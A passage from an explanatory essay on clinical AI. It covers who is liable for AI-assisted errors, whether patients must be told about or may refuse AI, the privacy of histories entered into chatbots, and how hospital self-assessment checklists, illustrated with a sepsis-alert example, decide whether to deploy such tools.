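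Every clinician said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. Doctors in general seem less certain. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors that Lawton and colleagues cite, only 30% clearly understood who would be responsible for a mistake made with AI.

In the same survey, 54% of the doctors said they would feel confident ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. The mock consultations suggest that this confidence may not last. Clinicians who disagreed with the tool described second-guessing themselves and feeling that they had missed something. One still disagreed with the tool but felt guilty about perhaps not knowing enough, and thought the tool had exposed this.

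Other people also tended to hold the clinician responsible. Actors played the patients in 53 consultations. In those that used AI, they would have held the clinician responsible 60% to 91% of the time, depending on the version of the AI, and the AI itself no more than 38% of the time. When a separate group of 27 clinicians reviewed transcripts and were asked who would be responsible for harm, they named the clinician alone in 30 of 67 answers (45%).

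The way the researchers asked this question may have influenced the result. The reported categories for the reviewers were the clinician, the patient, both, no one and "other". A reviewer who blamed the hospital or the developer had to write it under "other", and four named the hospital. The result shows that many people think of the clinician first, but it is weak evidence of how they would divide blame if every party were listed.

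Lawton and colleagues, whose team included a legal researcher, think the clinicians were right that they would probably be liable, though the clinicians' beliefs don't prove what a court would do. UK product liability law dates from 1987 and is hard to apply to AI, so patients would have little prospect of holding a developer responsible. The EU has updated its rules, but after Brexit the update does not apply in the UK.

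### Does liability make clinicians more careful?

A defender of the current system could reply that clinicians check AI advice because they are liable for what happens. Shared CAIRE offers some support. In one version, the AI had already agreed a plan with the patient and the clinician could approve it without a consultation, but every clinician who used this version chose to see the patient. Lawton and colleagues take this as a sign that they felt responsible for the outcome.

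This might not happen in a busy clinic, where seeing every patient would use up most of the time saved. Responsibility may not be the only explanation. The physicians who oversaw g-AMIE could also ask to see the patient, but they rarely did. Those studies used different tools and cases, and neither involved real patients or exposed physicians to a real risk of being sued.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, liability can strengthen a clinician's intention to prevent harm, but it does not give them the knowledge to recognise an error. It can also discourage them from acting on a suspicion. The clinician using the earlier tool, which had an error rate of 8%, rejected 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of right ones. If fear of having to defend an override made them reject only 1% of right outputs, they would catch only about 33% of wrong ones, under the same bell-curve assumption. If a missed error is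 ten times as harmful as a needless override, total harm would rise from 366 units to about 540.

Holding clinicians liable is most useful when they could have found the error by looking. The vertical scar was in the record, so it seems fair to expect the doctor to notice it. If the error was hidden in the software, making the doctor liable would not help the next doctor find it, but the developer could fix it for everyone.

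### How developers, hospitals and clinicians could share responsibility

Lawton and colleagues propose "clinician responsibility plus". Clinicians would remain responsible for their decisions, but the people who design, develop and deploy a system could also be liable. Until product liability law changes, hospitals would use only AI tools that provide information, not recommendations.

The clinicians in Shared CAIRE generally preferred the version that only provided information. But information is hard to separate from a recommendation. A tool that shows a very high risk that a scar will tear is effectively recommending a caesarean. In the studies that Parsons and colleagues reviewed, clinicians tended to prefer tools that recommended a specific step, so a ban on recommendations could remove the tools many find most useful.

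Lawton and colleagues also suggest contracts under which developers cover some or all of the cost when a clinician is held liable for following the AI's advice. This would be fairer to clinicians, but it could encourage them to defer to the algorithm. If the developer paid every claim over advice that was followed, doctors would bear the cost of a claim only when they had overridden the tool. A hospital could correct this by giving its clinicians the same protection when they override a tool and record a reasonable explanation.

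Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that healthcare provider groups in the United States are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. The groups argue that these companies are best equipped to evaluate the tools.

The groups represent people who would benefit from this change, but their argument is strong for problems that only the developer can test for or fix. It is weaker for decisions that each hospital makes. The sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory. If a hospital copied another hospital's threshold without checking it, the developer would not be the obvious party to blame.

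The UK's National Commission recommends contracts that would state this division explicitly for each risk. The AI Act also divides duties between developers and hospitals. Breaches of its high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but these fines do not compensate the patient.

| Approach | Who takes on more responsibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reform of product liability | Developer | Slow, and patients still have to show what went wrong |
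| Developer covers clinicians who follow its advice | Developer | Rewards agreement with the tool unless overrides have similar protection |
| Developer responsible for safety and performance | Developer | Does not cover a hospital's own settings and data |
| Contract that assigns each risk | Developer and hospital | Depends on the hospital's bargaining power |
| AI Act duties | Developer and hospital | Not yet in force for high-risk tools, and fines do not pay patients |

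These approaches can work together if each party is responsible for what it controls. The developer would answer for faults in the model and for limits it failed to disclose. The hospital would answer for the threshold, the data it supplies and the time it gives staff for checking. The clinician would answer for what they could reasonably have noticed about the patient and the advice.

Several of these things may go wrong at once, and a patient should not have to wait for compensation while three parties argue over a software log. The hospital could pay the patient first and then recover the developer's share under their contract. This would give hospitals a reason to refuse contracts that leave them with all the risk. A GP who uses a personal chatbot account has no such contract with the developer and would probably have to answer the claim alone.

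## How to weigh a tool's benefit against patient autonomy and privacy

A negligence claim requires harm, but a patient can have a grievance even when the diagnosis was right and nobody was hurt. The doctor may have used an AI without telling the patient, or after the patient asked them not to. The doctor may also have passed on a recommendation that put a long life ahead of a comfortable one, when the patient would have chosen comfort. These are all complaints about autonomy, a patient's ability to make their own decisions about their care, but they need different remedies. The patient may have a separate complaint about privacy if the doctor sent their history to a company the patient had never heard of.

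### Should doctors tell patients that they used AI?

In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Harvard law professor Cohen (2020) imagines a patient with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery and carefully explains the risks. The doctor does not tell him that an AI system analysed his records and recommended surgery over monitoring. Cohen concludes that under existing US case law the doctor would generally not be liable for leaving this out.

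Under one common legal standard, doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider material to the decision. Doctors base their recommendations on journal articles, half-remembered lectures and the last 30 patients they treated, and nobody expects them to list these. If AI is just another input, they need not mention it either.

The comparison gets weaker as the AI does more of the work. In a 1983 New Jersey case, a patient agreed to an operation by one surgeon but a different surgeon performed it, which breached the duty of informed consent. Cohen thinks a doctor who automatically adopts an AI's recommendation comes closer to this kind of substitution. He also sees a stronger case for disclosure if the patient asks about AI, if nobody can explain how the tool reaches its conclusions, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs.

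Whether AI is an input or a substitute depends on how well the doctor checks it. In the Shanghai insulin trial, the software was an input if the physicians thought about each dose, but it had in effect replaced them if they confirmed the doses out of habit. Patients have no way to know which happened, and often the hospital doesn't know either.

Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, goes further than Cohen in arguing that doctors have no ethical duty to disclose that they use decision support. If a tool is too unreliable, the hospital should fix it or stop using it. Warning the patient instead would shift responsibility away from the hospital, the regulator and the developer. Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can settle what doctors must disclose. In a homophobic society, many patients might choose differently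 if they knew their doctor was gay, but the doctor would not be obliged to tell them.

*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, a study that interviewed patients, disputes the comparison with ordinary tools.

 

According to the study, AI tools often cannot show how they reached an output, and their record of proven benefit is uneven. They also tend to prompt an action instead of just providing information, and hospitals usually push them to clinicians who did not ask for them. This description fits a sepsis alert well but is less accurate for a chatbot that a doctor chooses to consult.

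I think Hatherley is right that telling patients about a bad tool doesn't make it safe, but a patient who knows about the tool can sometimes help correct it. The patient in the walk-up building, whom the discharge software recommended sending home, could have mentioned the stairs if somebody had told him the assumptions behind the recommendation. A line in the admission papers saying that the hospital uses AI would not have prompted him to mention them. Cohen makes a similar point about vague consent forms, which satisfy a ritual and tell patients almost nothing. The danger is that disclosure serves as absolution, as the title of an editorial by Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, suggests.

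### What patients say they want

*Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* surveyed 2,021 US adults. 62.7% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important for them, and only 4.8% did not find it important. Michelle Mello and her Stanford colleagues, quoted in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), say that in recent surveys 60% of US adults would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly.

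The notification survey asked about AI in general and didn't ask people what they would give up to be told. People might answer differently if the explanation took two minutes of a ten-minute appointment. Their answers also depend on what the AI does. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 patients said it was important to hear about every use of AI in their care, yet in the focus groups, some were content not to hear about minor uses such as scheduling.

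Many people may also find it hard to picture what the question is about. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed patients in a US safety-net health system and found that only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosing disease. Just 5% of invited patients responded, and the true share who had heard of it could be lower if people interested in technology were more likely to reply.

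Disclosure can also reduce trust in the doctor somewhat. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a physician whose description either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, or did not mention AI.

| What participants read | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
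| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered the ratings, and the differences between the three uses were not statistically significant. A doctor who mentions paperwork software may lose about as much trust as one who mentions a diagnostic tool. This is a good reason not to give patients a list of every AI product in use.

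The experiment is a weaker reason to keep quiet about AI that affects a diagnosis. Participants judged a stranger from a short description, and patients may react differently when their own doctor explains what a tool adds. The experiment also did not test how people feel when they later learn that a doctor hid the use of AI from them. And if a tool is unreliable, patients are right to trust its advice less.

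### What disclosure laws require

The general law of consent still seems to be roughly as Cohen described it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that in most cases it does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI. But legislators have started to add specific duties, with different triggers. Suppose a doctor asks an AI for possible diagnoses, reads the answer and then talks to the patient herself.

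| Law | What triggers disclosure | Must this doctor tell the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 (passed 2024) | Generative AI produces a message to a patient about their clinical information, and no licensed professional reviews it | No |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 (passed 2025) | A health practitioner uses AI for diagnostic purposes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | A person interacts directly with an AI system | No |
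| Italy, Law 132 of 2025 | A clinician uses AI in the patient's care | Yes |

The two European entries come from *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, which adds that Article 50(1) has applied since 2 August 2026.

California's law lets a professional's review replace the notice to the patient, which makes sense if the review is careful. But a doctor who skims 20 drafted messages between appointments may send all of them without a notice, and the patients would have no particular reason to read them critically.

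The same review of gynaecology and obstetrics suggests a narrower rule than Italy's, under which doctors would generally tell patients when AI meaningfully influences diagnosis, prognosis, counselling or the choice of treatment. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, Mello and her colleagues also reject disclosure of every tool because they think it is impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode trust.

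### Can patients refuse AI?

A patient who knows about a tool may not want the doctor to use it. The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse AI in diagnosis and treatment planning. In the part of their argument that Hatherley sets out, patients may act on rational concerns about the future of society, such as the fear that a few companies will monopolise diagnosis. A patient could therefore refuse a tool that would help them personally, much as a shopper might boycott a cheap and well-made product.

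Hatherley replies that this right would be far too broad. Patients have long had rational concerns about managed care, where insurers limit the treatments they pay for, but they can't opt out of it on those grounds. And once manufacturers build AI into X-ray machines and heart monitors, hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment for patients who refuse it. *Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020) accepts the right but rejects this defence of it, because someone would have to judge whether each patient's ideology or religion was rational enough.

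The loss from refusing a tool varies greatly between tools, and a hospital can sometimes estimate it. Based on figures from the Boston sepsis study, a patient who refused the model would give up roughly a 2 in 100 chance of a correct early alert and avoid a 12 in 100 chance of a false one. Some patients might reasonably decline, though nobody can tell them how often an early alert would have changed the outcome. A doctor loses nothing by leaving a chatbot closed, and the patient loses only whatever the chatbot would have added.

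*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* offers a workable compromise, in which doctors respect a patient's refusal if there is a clinically reasonable alternative that does not cause unjustified delay or worse care.

Patients can also challenge a result without rejecting the tool. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, lists a right to contest AI-supported decisions and a right to a second opinion alongside the right to refuse. In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2022) argue that the second opinion need not come from a physician. A second AI, though, may make the same mistakes as the first. For most patients, a right to contest seems more useful than a right to refuse, because they keep the tool's benefit and can still ask a person to look again.

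### Whose priorities shape the recommendation?

A recommendation can conflict with a patient's priorities even if the doctor has disclosed the AI and the patient has accepted it. Hatherley describes the ethicist Rosalind McDougall's example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments likely to maximise a patient's lifespan above those likely to give the best quality of life. A patient who would prefer one good year to two bad ones could find their best option near the bottom of the list.

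Jonathan Birch and colleagues, whom Hatherley also cites, find the same problem in thresholds. Suppose a tool estimates the risk of cancer and recommends a biopsy if the risk is high enough. Count the harm of an unnecessary biopsy as 1 and the harm of a missed cancer as k. For a patient with risk p, skipping the biopsy has an expected harm of pk, and having it has an expected harm of 1 − p. The biopsy is the better choice if

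p > 1 / (1 + k).

A patient who considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should have the biopsy if the risk of cancer is above 10%. The threshold is 20% for a patient who dreads the procedure and considers a missed cancer only four times as bad. If both have a 15% risk, only the first should have the biopsy. A tool with a fixed 10% threshold would recommend it to both, and its advice to the second patient would be wrong even if its risk estimate were perfect.

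Hatherley considers this threat negligible if the tool only assists and the doctor knows which values it contains and discusses the options with the patient. Textbooks also contain values, and doctors have their own. But many doctors can't see a tool's threshold, let alone the reasons for it. Recommendations also influence the people who read them, even when the advice is poor, as Sivaraman's team found in its study of sepsis treatment.

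Gerdes argues in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare* that patients could be worse off if a tool did not rank treatments at all. They would have to compare the options in pairs, and five treatments make ten pairs. Someone who is frightened and ill could easily give up. Gerdes therefore sees a ranked list as a starting point that the patient and doctor can rearrange.

Gerdes is right about the overload, but every ranking needs a criterion. A tool could show two short lists, one ordered by expected survival and one by side effects. If the same treatment came top of both, the patient's choice would be easy. If not, they would see what they had to trade. Cohen suggests that the doctor and patient instead change some of the inputs together and watch how the recommendation changes. He doubts that rushed doctors would have time for this except in the most serious decisions.

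### Where a patient's history goes

Patients can agree to a treatment without agreeing to how their data will be used. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* separates consent to the treatment from the question of AI's role in the decision and from the lawful processing of health data. A patient may be glad their doctor asked an AI for help and still object to a technology company keeping their psychiatric history.

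When a doctor types a patient's history into a public chatbot, the text goes to the developer's servers, possibly in another country, and the developer stores it under the doctor's account. With many consumer accounts, the developer may use conversations to train later models unless the user opts out, and its staff may read some conversations to investigate misuse.

The developer may keep a copy of the conversation for a time after the doctor deletes it. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The patient never agreed to these terms. The doctor's practice may not know that she shared anything, in which case it could not tell a patient who asked.

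An approved system may also send the history to an outside company, as Penda's AI Consult did. The main difference is that the practice has a contract with the company. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, a company that processes data on a practice's behalf must follow the practice's instructions. In the United States, the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, requires a written agreement with such companies. The practice can use the contract to forbid training on its patients' data and set a date for deletion.

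Patient data may be reused even after a tool is approved. *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, an interview study in Northern Ireland, reports that NHS information for patients treats consent to AI in their care as implied and states that NHS collaborators may train their AI models on patient data. In *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use*, 64.3% of 199 participants were comfortable with their medical information being used to build AI tools, but 91% wanted to be told about it.

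Removing the patient's name protects privacy less than it seems to, especially if the user account reveals where the doctor works. In a practice with 10,000 patients, a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would be expected in about one, so the names of the disease and the doctor could be enough to identify the patient. But "a woman in her fifties with high blood pressure" would fit many patients at the same practice.

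Identifying someone this way would require access to the conversation and some knowledge of the area. The chance of that is probably small for any one prompt, but the harm can be severe and permanent because a patient can't make a leaked diagnosis private again.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

Data protection law also provides for human oversight. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are narrower for decisions that use health data. Decision support usually falls outside the article because a clinician makes the final decision. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that rules like this leave the human's role unclear.

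European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The person reviewing a decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also applies a test of "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

These tests are less useful for judging whether the person had the time and attention to use that authority. A physician who confirms 30 insulin doses in ten minutes may have the authority and competence to change every one, but has only 20 seconds to review each patient's data.

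A decision may legally count as automated even if a person has the final say. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The case was about loans, and it is unclear how courts would apply it to medicine. But if staff almost always followed a triage score, a patient could plausibly argue that the software had made the decision.

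To defend itself, a hospital would need more than a log of approvals. It could show which data the clinician opened, how long they spent on the case, and how often they changed an output for a good reason. It needs much the same evidence to find out whether its oversight works.

### A GP's decision about one patient

Suppose a 24-year-old trainee police officer tells his GP that his feet have been numb for three weeks and he has started to stumble. He also tells her that he inhales nitrous oxide (laughing gas) most weekends and spent a month in a psychiatric hospital when he was 19, and he asks her to keep both facts to herself.

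The GP is not sure what is wrong. Heavy use of nitrous oxide stops vitamin B12 from working properly and can damage the nerves, sometimes permanently if treatment comes late. We assume the GP does not know this. The patient's nitrous oxide use is one of the details he most wants to hide and the one most likely to explain his symptoms.

She has several ways to get help. The figures below are invented to show the reasoning, and they already allow for cases where wrong advice would mislead her.

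| Option | Correct diagnoses that day, per 1,000 such patients | Who receives his history |
|---|---|---|
| Her usual references | 600 | Nobody |
| A general question to a public chatbot | 680 | Nobody |
| His full history in a public chatbot | 720 | The developer, under its own terms |
| His full history in an approved system | 720 | The practice's supplier, under a contract |
| A phone call to a neurologist | 750, if one is available | A doctor with a duty of confidentiality |

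The general question might be which recreational drugs can cause numb feet and unsteady walking. Asking it reveals nothing about this patient, yet in the example it leads to 80 of the 120 extra diagnoses that the full history would. However, the GP has to suspect already that drugs might be relevant.

Entering the full history gains another 40 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If a late diagnosis leaves one patient in 20 with lasting nerve damage, this would spare 2 patients in 1,000. Against this, let q be the chance that the history reaches somebody who recognises him and harms his career, and suppose that he considers this r times as bad as lasting nerve damage. Sharing the history does more good than harm only if

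q × r < 0.002.

If he considers the two equally bad, the chance of exposure would have to be below 1 in 500. If he considers exposure three times as bad, the chance would have to be below 1 in 1,500.

The true chance may well be lower than either figure, but nobody has measured it. So this calculation could favour typing his whole history into a public chatbot. That still would not justify doing it, because he told her these things in confidence and she would be giving them to a company without his agreement. Professional guidance and data protection law also limit what she may share, whatever the odds. And if the practice has an approved system, the public chatbot offers no extra benefit to justify the extra risk.

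The calculation is more useful for ruling options out and for showing which facts matter. It also gives her a reason to share less even in the approved system. The psychiatric admission probably has little to do with his numb feet, unless he still takes medication from that time. She could enter his age, symptoms and nitrous oxide use, and leave out the admission and his job.

*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) makes a stronger claim for using the tool, arguing that doctors have no right to ignore AI support if it has proven benefits for the patient. They may still depart from its advice if they have reason to think it is wrong for this patient. But the argument depends on proof of benefit for the decision at hand, and nobody has shown that a chatbot helps patients like this one recover. The GP therefore has no duty to use one here, though she may reasonably choose to.

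She should also ask him. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes an explanation that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician says in one sentence that an AI will assist and that a human remains responsible, then briefly summarizes the tool's limits and offers care without the tool. She could not do this for every tool, but it seems a fair use of time for the few patients whose histories she wants to enter.

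*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that "weighing" ethical principles gives doctors little guidance, and that patients should help interpret what an AI produces. In this appointment, the GP could turn the screen towards the patient and agree with him on what to type. He might notice that she had written "occasional" use when he had said most weekends, and correcting this could change the AI's answer. The patient would then be doing some of the oversight as well as giving consent.

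Two reasonable GPs could choose differently on the same facts. One might enter the trimmed history in the approved system, with the patient's agreement, because his walking is getting worse and no neurologist will call back before Monday. The other might ask the tool only the general question and keep trying the hospital, because the patient is clearly terrified for his career and the tool's benefit is unproven.

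Part of their disagreement is about facts. If the practice found that the approved system rarely gave better answers than a general question did, the first GP would have less reason to use it. If a neurologist were available by phone, both GPs would probably consult the neurologist. But they may also disagree about how much risk of nerve damage is worth taking to protect the patient's secret, and better data would not settle that. The patient has to live with either outcome, so if he understands the risks, his answer should count for more than either doctor's.

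## How self-assessment tools for deployment are built and whether they work

Somebody had to approve the system before the GP could offer it to her patient. Hospitals and practices can make that decision with a self-assessment tool, a structured set of questions that they answer themselves about whether and how to use an AI product.

In *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, Chew and Ngiam reviewed 30 guidelines, checklists and frameworks for medical AI. They warn that people who face so many long and similar documents may overlook the most important practices, so they combined the 30 into one compact framework.

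### Who answers the questions, and with what evidence

The American Medical Association (AMA) wrote its *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) for physicians without deep technical knowledge. The guide covers five domains: what the software is for and who should use it, whether its training and test data resemble the physician's patients, its risks, its performance, and how it fits into daily work. Each domain has "areas to watch", such as a vendor who calls a product "validated" without explaining how. These are reasons to ask more questions but may not disqualify the product. The AMA leaves physicians to decide how much risk is acceptable.

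The *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI Initial Planning Checkpoint* (2024) comes from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group whose members include health systems and technology companies. It divides the work between two people. A Reporter collects documents as proof for each question, and a Reviewer reads them and marks the criterion as met, partly met or not met.

One of CHAI's sample entries shows why this helps. The question is whether the team will compare outcomes between groups of patients. The Reporter writes that outcomes were similar for every group except Black patients, who had more emergency admissions after discharge at the same risk threshold. The Reviewer marks this "Partial" and asks which threshold the team selected and why. A team that only had to tick "yes, we compared the groups" could have passed without anyone discussing the result.

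The University of Rochester Medical Center (URMC) has a quicker first screen, the *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025). Teams answer its 27 questions with "Yes", "No" or "Unclear". A "No" to any of the ten starred questions should pause the project and send the team to an ethics consultation. URMC also recommends a pause if any section has more than two answers of "No" or "Unclear".

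For the Hamburg bachelor's thesis *Adoption of AI-driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Kucenko (2025) collected 227 questions from 76 documents and four expert interviews, then wrote a 20-question checklist. The checklist specifies whether the vendor, the hospital or both should answer each question. A single "no" does not rule the software out, but the hospital should look for ways to fix the problem.

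Many of Kucenko's 227 questions follow the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2020. ALTAI is for AI in any industry and has seven requirements, including privacy, transparency and human oversight. Its oversight questions cover whether users might rely on the system too much and whether a person approves each output. An online version charts how well the system meets each requirement.

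Macrae (2026), in *Systemic AI Safety*, writes for whole health systems as well as single hospitals. His 12 questions cannot be answered with a tick because they are about how something will happen and who will do it, such as how staff will learn to recognise and report AI safety concerns, and who will review the reports.

Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose making the decision in stages. Clinicians and administrators first reject software with no scientific justification or a very weak one. They then look for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, weigh harms against benefits, and classify the software as minimal, moderate or high risk. Riskier software needs more human oversight and stronger evidence.

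| Assessment | Who answers | Evidence for an answer | How answers combine | What a bad answer triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | Physicians, with information from the vendor | Product documents, published studies | Physician's judgement | More questions |
| CHAI | A Reporter, then a Reviewer | A document for each criterion | Reviewer's summary of benefits and risks | No automatic stop |
| URMC | The project team | Optional notes | Count of "No" and "Unclear" in each section | Pause and ethics consultation |
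| Kucenko | Vendor, hospital or both | Requested from the vendor and hospital departments | Team's judgement | A search for ways to fix the gap |
| ALTAI | The organisation's own team | Depends on the question | A profile of seven requirements | Recommendations |
| Macrae | Health organisations and those who run the system | None specified | They don't | Discussion |
| Allen and colleagues | Clinicians and administrators | Trials, other data or expert opinion | Stages, then a risk category | Rejection, or use with more oversight |

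These assessments differ greatly in how much they cover clinicians' checking of the software's output. Only 10 of Kucenko's 227 questions come under human agency and oversight, and none of the final 20 mentions a clinician overriding the software. A hospital could answer all 20 well without knowing whether its staff can reject a wrong output.

CHAI (2024) comes closest to asking whether oversight works. Its checklist for software already in use covers whether the hospital has a way to measure automation bias, such as detecting incorrect outputs and checking how they affected later decisions. It also covers whether users are ignoring the software and what happens when they disagree with it.

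### Why a total score can hide a fatal gap

Some assessments add up the answers into a single score. Kucenko mentions an ethics questionnaire from GSMA, the trade body for mobile phone networks, that gives an overall ethical score. A score makes products easy to compare, but strengths in one area can hide a disqualifying weakness in another. If an assessment has 20 questions worth 5 points each and a pass mark of 75, software that is perfect except that clinicians cannot override it would pass with 95.

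The obvious fix is to give the override question more points. But if failing it alone should mean failing the assessment, it has to carry more than 25 of the 100 points, so at most three questions can have this power. In general, if a "no" to any one of k questions should stop a project, the pass mark has to be higher than

1 − 1/k

of the total. With ten such questions, the number that URMC stars, the pass mark would have to be above 90%, and software that lost a tenth of its points on minor matters would fail too.

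A stop rule avoids this problem because good answers elsewhere cannot make up for a bad answer to a critical question. The first stage of Allen and colleagues' method uses such a rule, so software without a scientific justification goes no further.

Their risk stage is closer to a score. For each harm and benefit, the team multiplies together its probability, its size and the uncertainty of those estimates. Allen and colleagues define uncertainty as 1 divided by confidence, so a team that is 50% confident multiplies by 2. This makes sense for harms, because a poorly understood risk should count for more. But taken literally, it also inflates uncertain benefits. A benefit worth 10 units would count as 20 at 50% confidence and as 40 at 25%. Multiplying benefits by confidence instead would give 5 and 2.5.

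Stop rules can also go wrong because they treat every "No" as the bad answer. One starred question on URMC's checklist asks whether the AI uses sensitive attributes, such as race or gender, to make predictions. Software that doesn't use them would trigger an immediate pause, and software that does would pass.

Three questions without stars have the same problem. They ask whether the software gives medical advice to patients, predicts stigmatised conditions or targets vulnerable groups. A sepsis alert for nurses does none of these things, so it gets three "No" answers in one section, and the rule recommends a pause even if the safety plan is flawless. A chatbot that advised teenagers about drug abuse would get three "Yes" answers.

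The rules are too lenient on "Unclear" answers, which do not trigger the immediate pause even for starred questions. A team could mark "Unclear" for both questions about whether anyone plans to test the software, one on safety and one on efficacy, and carry on if the rest of that section looked fine. Up to eight of the ten starred questions could be marked "Unclear" without triggering either rule.

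URMC describes the checklist as an early screen to start a conversation, and a sensible team would probably notice these problems. URMC could also fix them easily by rewording the questions so that "Yes" is always the safe answer, and by treating "Unclear" as "No" until someone finds the answer.

Having too many stop rules is harder to fix. If a team has a 5% chance of misreading each stop question and wrongly answering "No", ten questions would halt about 40% of good projects (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Teams that keep running into needless pauses could easily learn to tick "Yes", much as nurses learn to dismiss false alarms.

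### Should this emergency department use a sepsis tool?

Suppose an emergency department that sees 200 patients a day is considering software that predicts sepsis. All figures in this example are invented. The vendor reports a sensitivity of 80% from a study at other hospitals. The department runs the software for 50 days without showing staff its alerts. The software scores 10,000 visits, and the patient has sepsis in 200 of them.

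At the vendor's threshold, the software would have sent alerts for 140 of the 200 patients with sepsis (70%) and 980 of the other 9,800 (10%), or seven false alarms for every true one. But doctors had already started treating 100 of the 140 for sepsis before the alert would have appeared. Staff would have learned something new from only 40 alerts, fewer than one a day.

If each of the 1,120 alerts takes two minutes to check, staff would spend about 56 minutes for each useful alert. That might be time well spent. The AMA advises that emergency triage tools should emphasise sensitivity, even if this causes some false alarms, because missing a critical case is so dangerous. But a silent run cannot show whether staff would have acted on the 40 useful alerts, or whether acting sooner would have helped the patients.

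The department then answers a sample of questions adapted from the checklists:

| Question | What the department finds | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the software accurate enough for this use? (Kucenko) | It flags 70% of sepsis cases, but only 40 alerts in 50 days are new information | Unclear | Measure the benefit in a pilot |
| Can staff cope with the extra work? (AMA) | About 22 alerts a day, or 45 minutes of checking | Probably | Give one nurse per shift time for this |
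| Can staff override it? (URMC) | They can dismiss an alert, but it returns at the next update | Partly | Vendor must change this first |
| Can patients opt out? (URMC) | Staff cannot hide the alerts for one patient | No | Pause until they can |
| Has the hospital decided what to tell patients, and why? (CHAI) | A general notice, and a conversation if an alert changes their care | Yes | None |
| Is there a limit on how long anyone keeps the data? (URMC) | The draft contract lets the vendor keep records indefinitely and reuse them | No | Change the contract |

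The software's local accuracy may differ by language. Among the 200 patients with sepsis, it flagged 12 of the 24 who did not speak English (50%) and 128 of the other 176 (73%). This gap is worrying, but with only 24 patients, the true rate for those who do not speak English could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Nobody knows yet whether the software works equally well for both groups.

Override is hard to get right because a dismissed alert that returns every 15 minutes would soon frustrate staff, but if it never returns, they could miss a patient who is getting worse. The department asks the vendor to keep a dismissed alert off for four hours unless the score rises by at least 10 points.

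The checklists lead to different results on consent. Under URMC's rule, the missing opt-out stops the project. CHAI's question about patients requires only a decision on what to tell them and a reason for it, so a documented policy is enough. A patient confused by sepsis could hardly use an opt-out, but others could. Offering one is easy here because the hospital can hide the alerts for anyone who objects, and staff will assess that patient as they do today.

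The department also sends the contract back. TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification* describes a possible model. Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, negotiates contracts that bar vendors from using its patients' data for their own benefit unless they show how sharing it would improve those patients' care.

The department decides to run a pilot once the vendor has fixed the alerts and the contract, and once staff can hide alerts for patients who object. It would refuse the software if the vendor did not agree to these conditions. Deploying the software straight away would mean accepting 980 false alarms every 50 days for a benefit that nobody has measured.

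Allen and colleagues' method supports a similar conclusion. They assign a moderate risk rating to LLMs that judge how urgently emergency patients need care. This rating calls for regular human oversight, a comparative study and approval from a research ethics committee. A sepsis score is a different kind of software, but it affects similar decisions.

For six months, the hospital switches the alerts on in randomly chosen weeks and runs the software silently in the others. The main measure is how soon patients with sepsis receive antibiotics. The department also needs to track treatment times for the patients with sepsis whom the software misses, about 60 every 50 days. If these patients are treated later in the weeks with alerts, staff may have started to wait for the software to prompt them. The pilot would include about 110 such patients in each set of weeks, enough to detect a large delay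 but not a small one.

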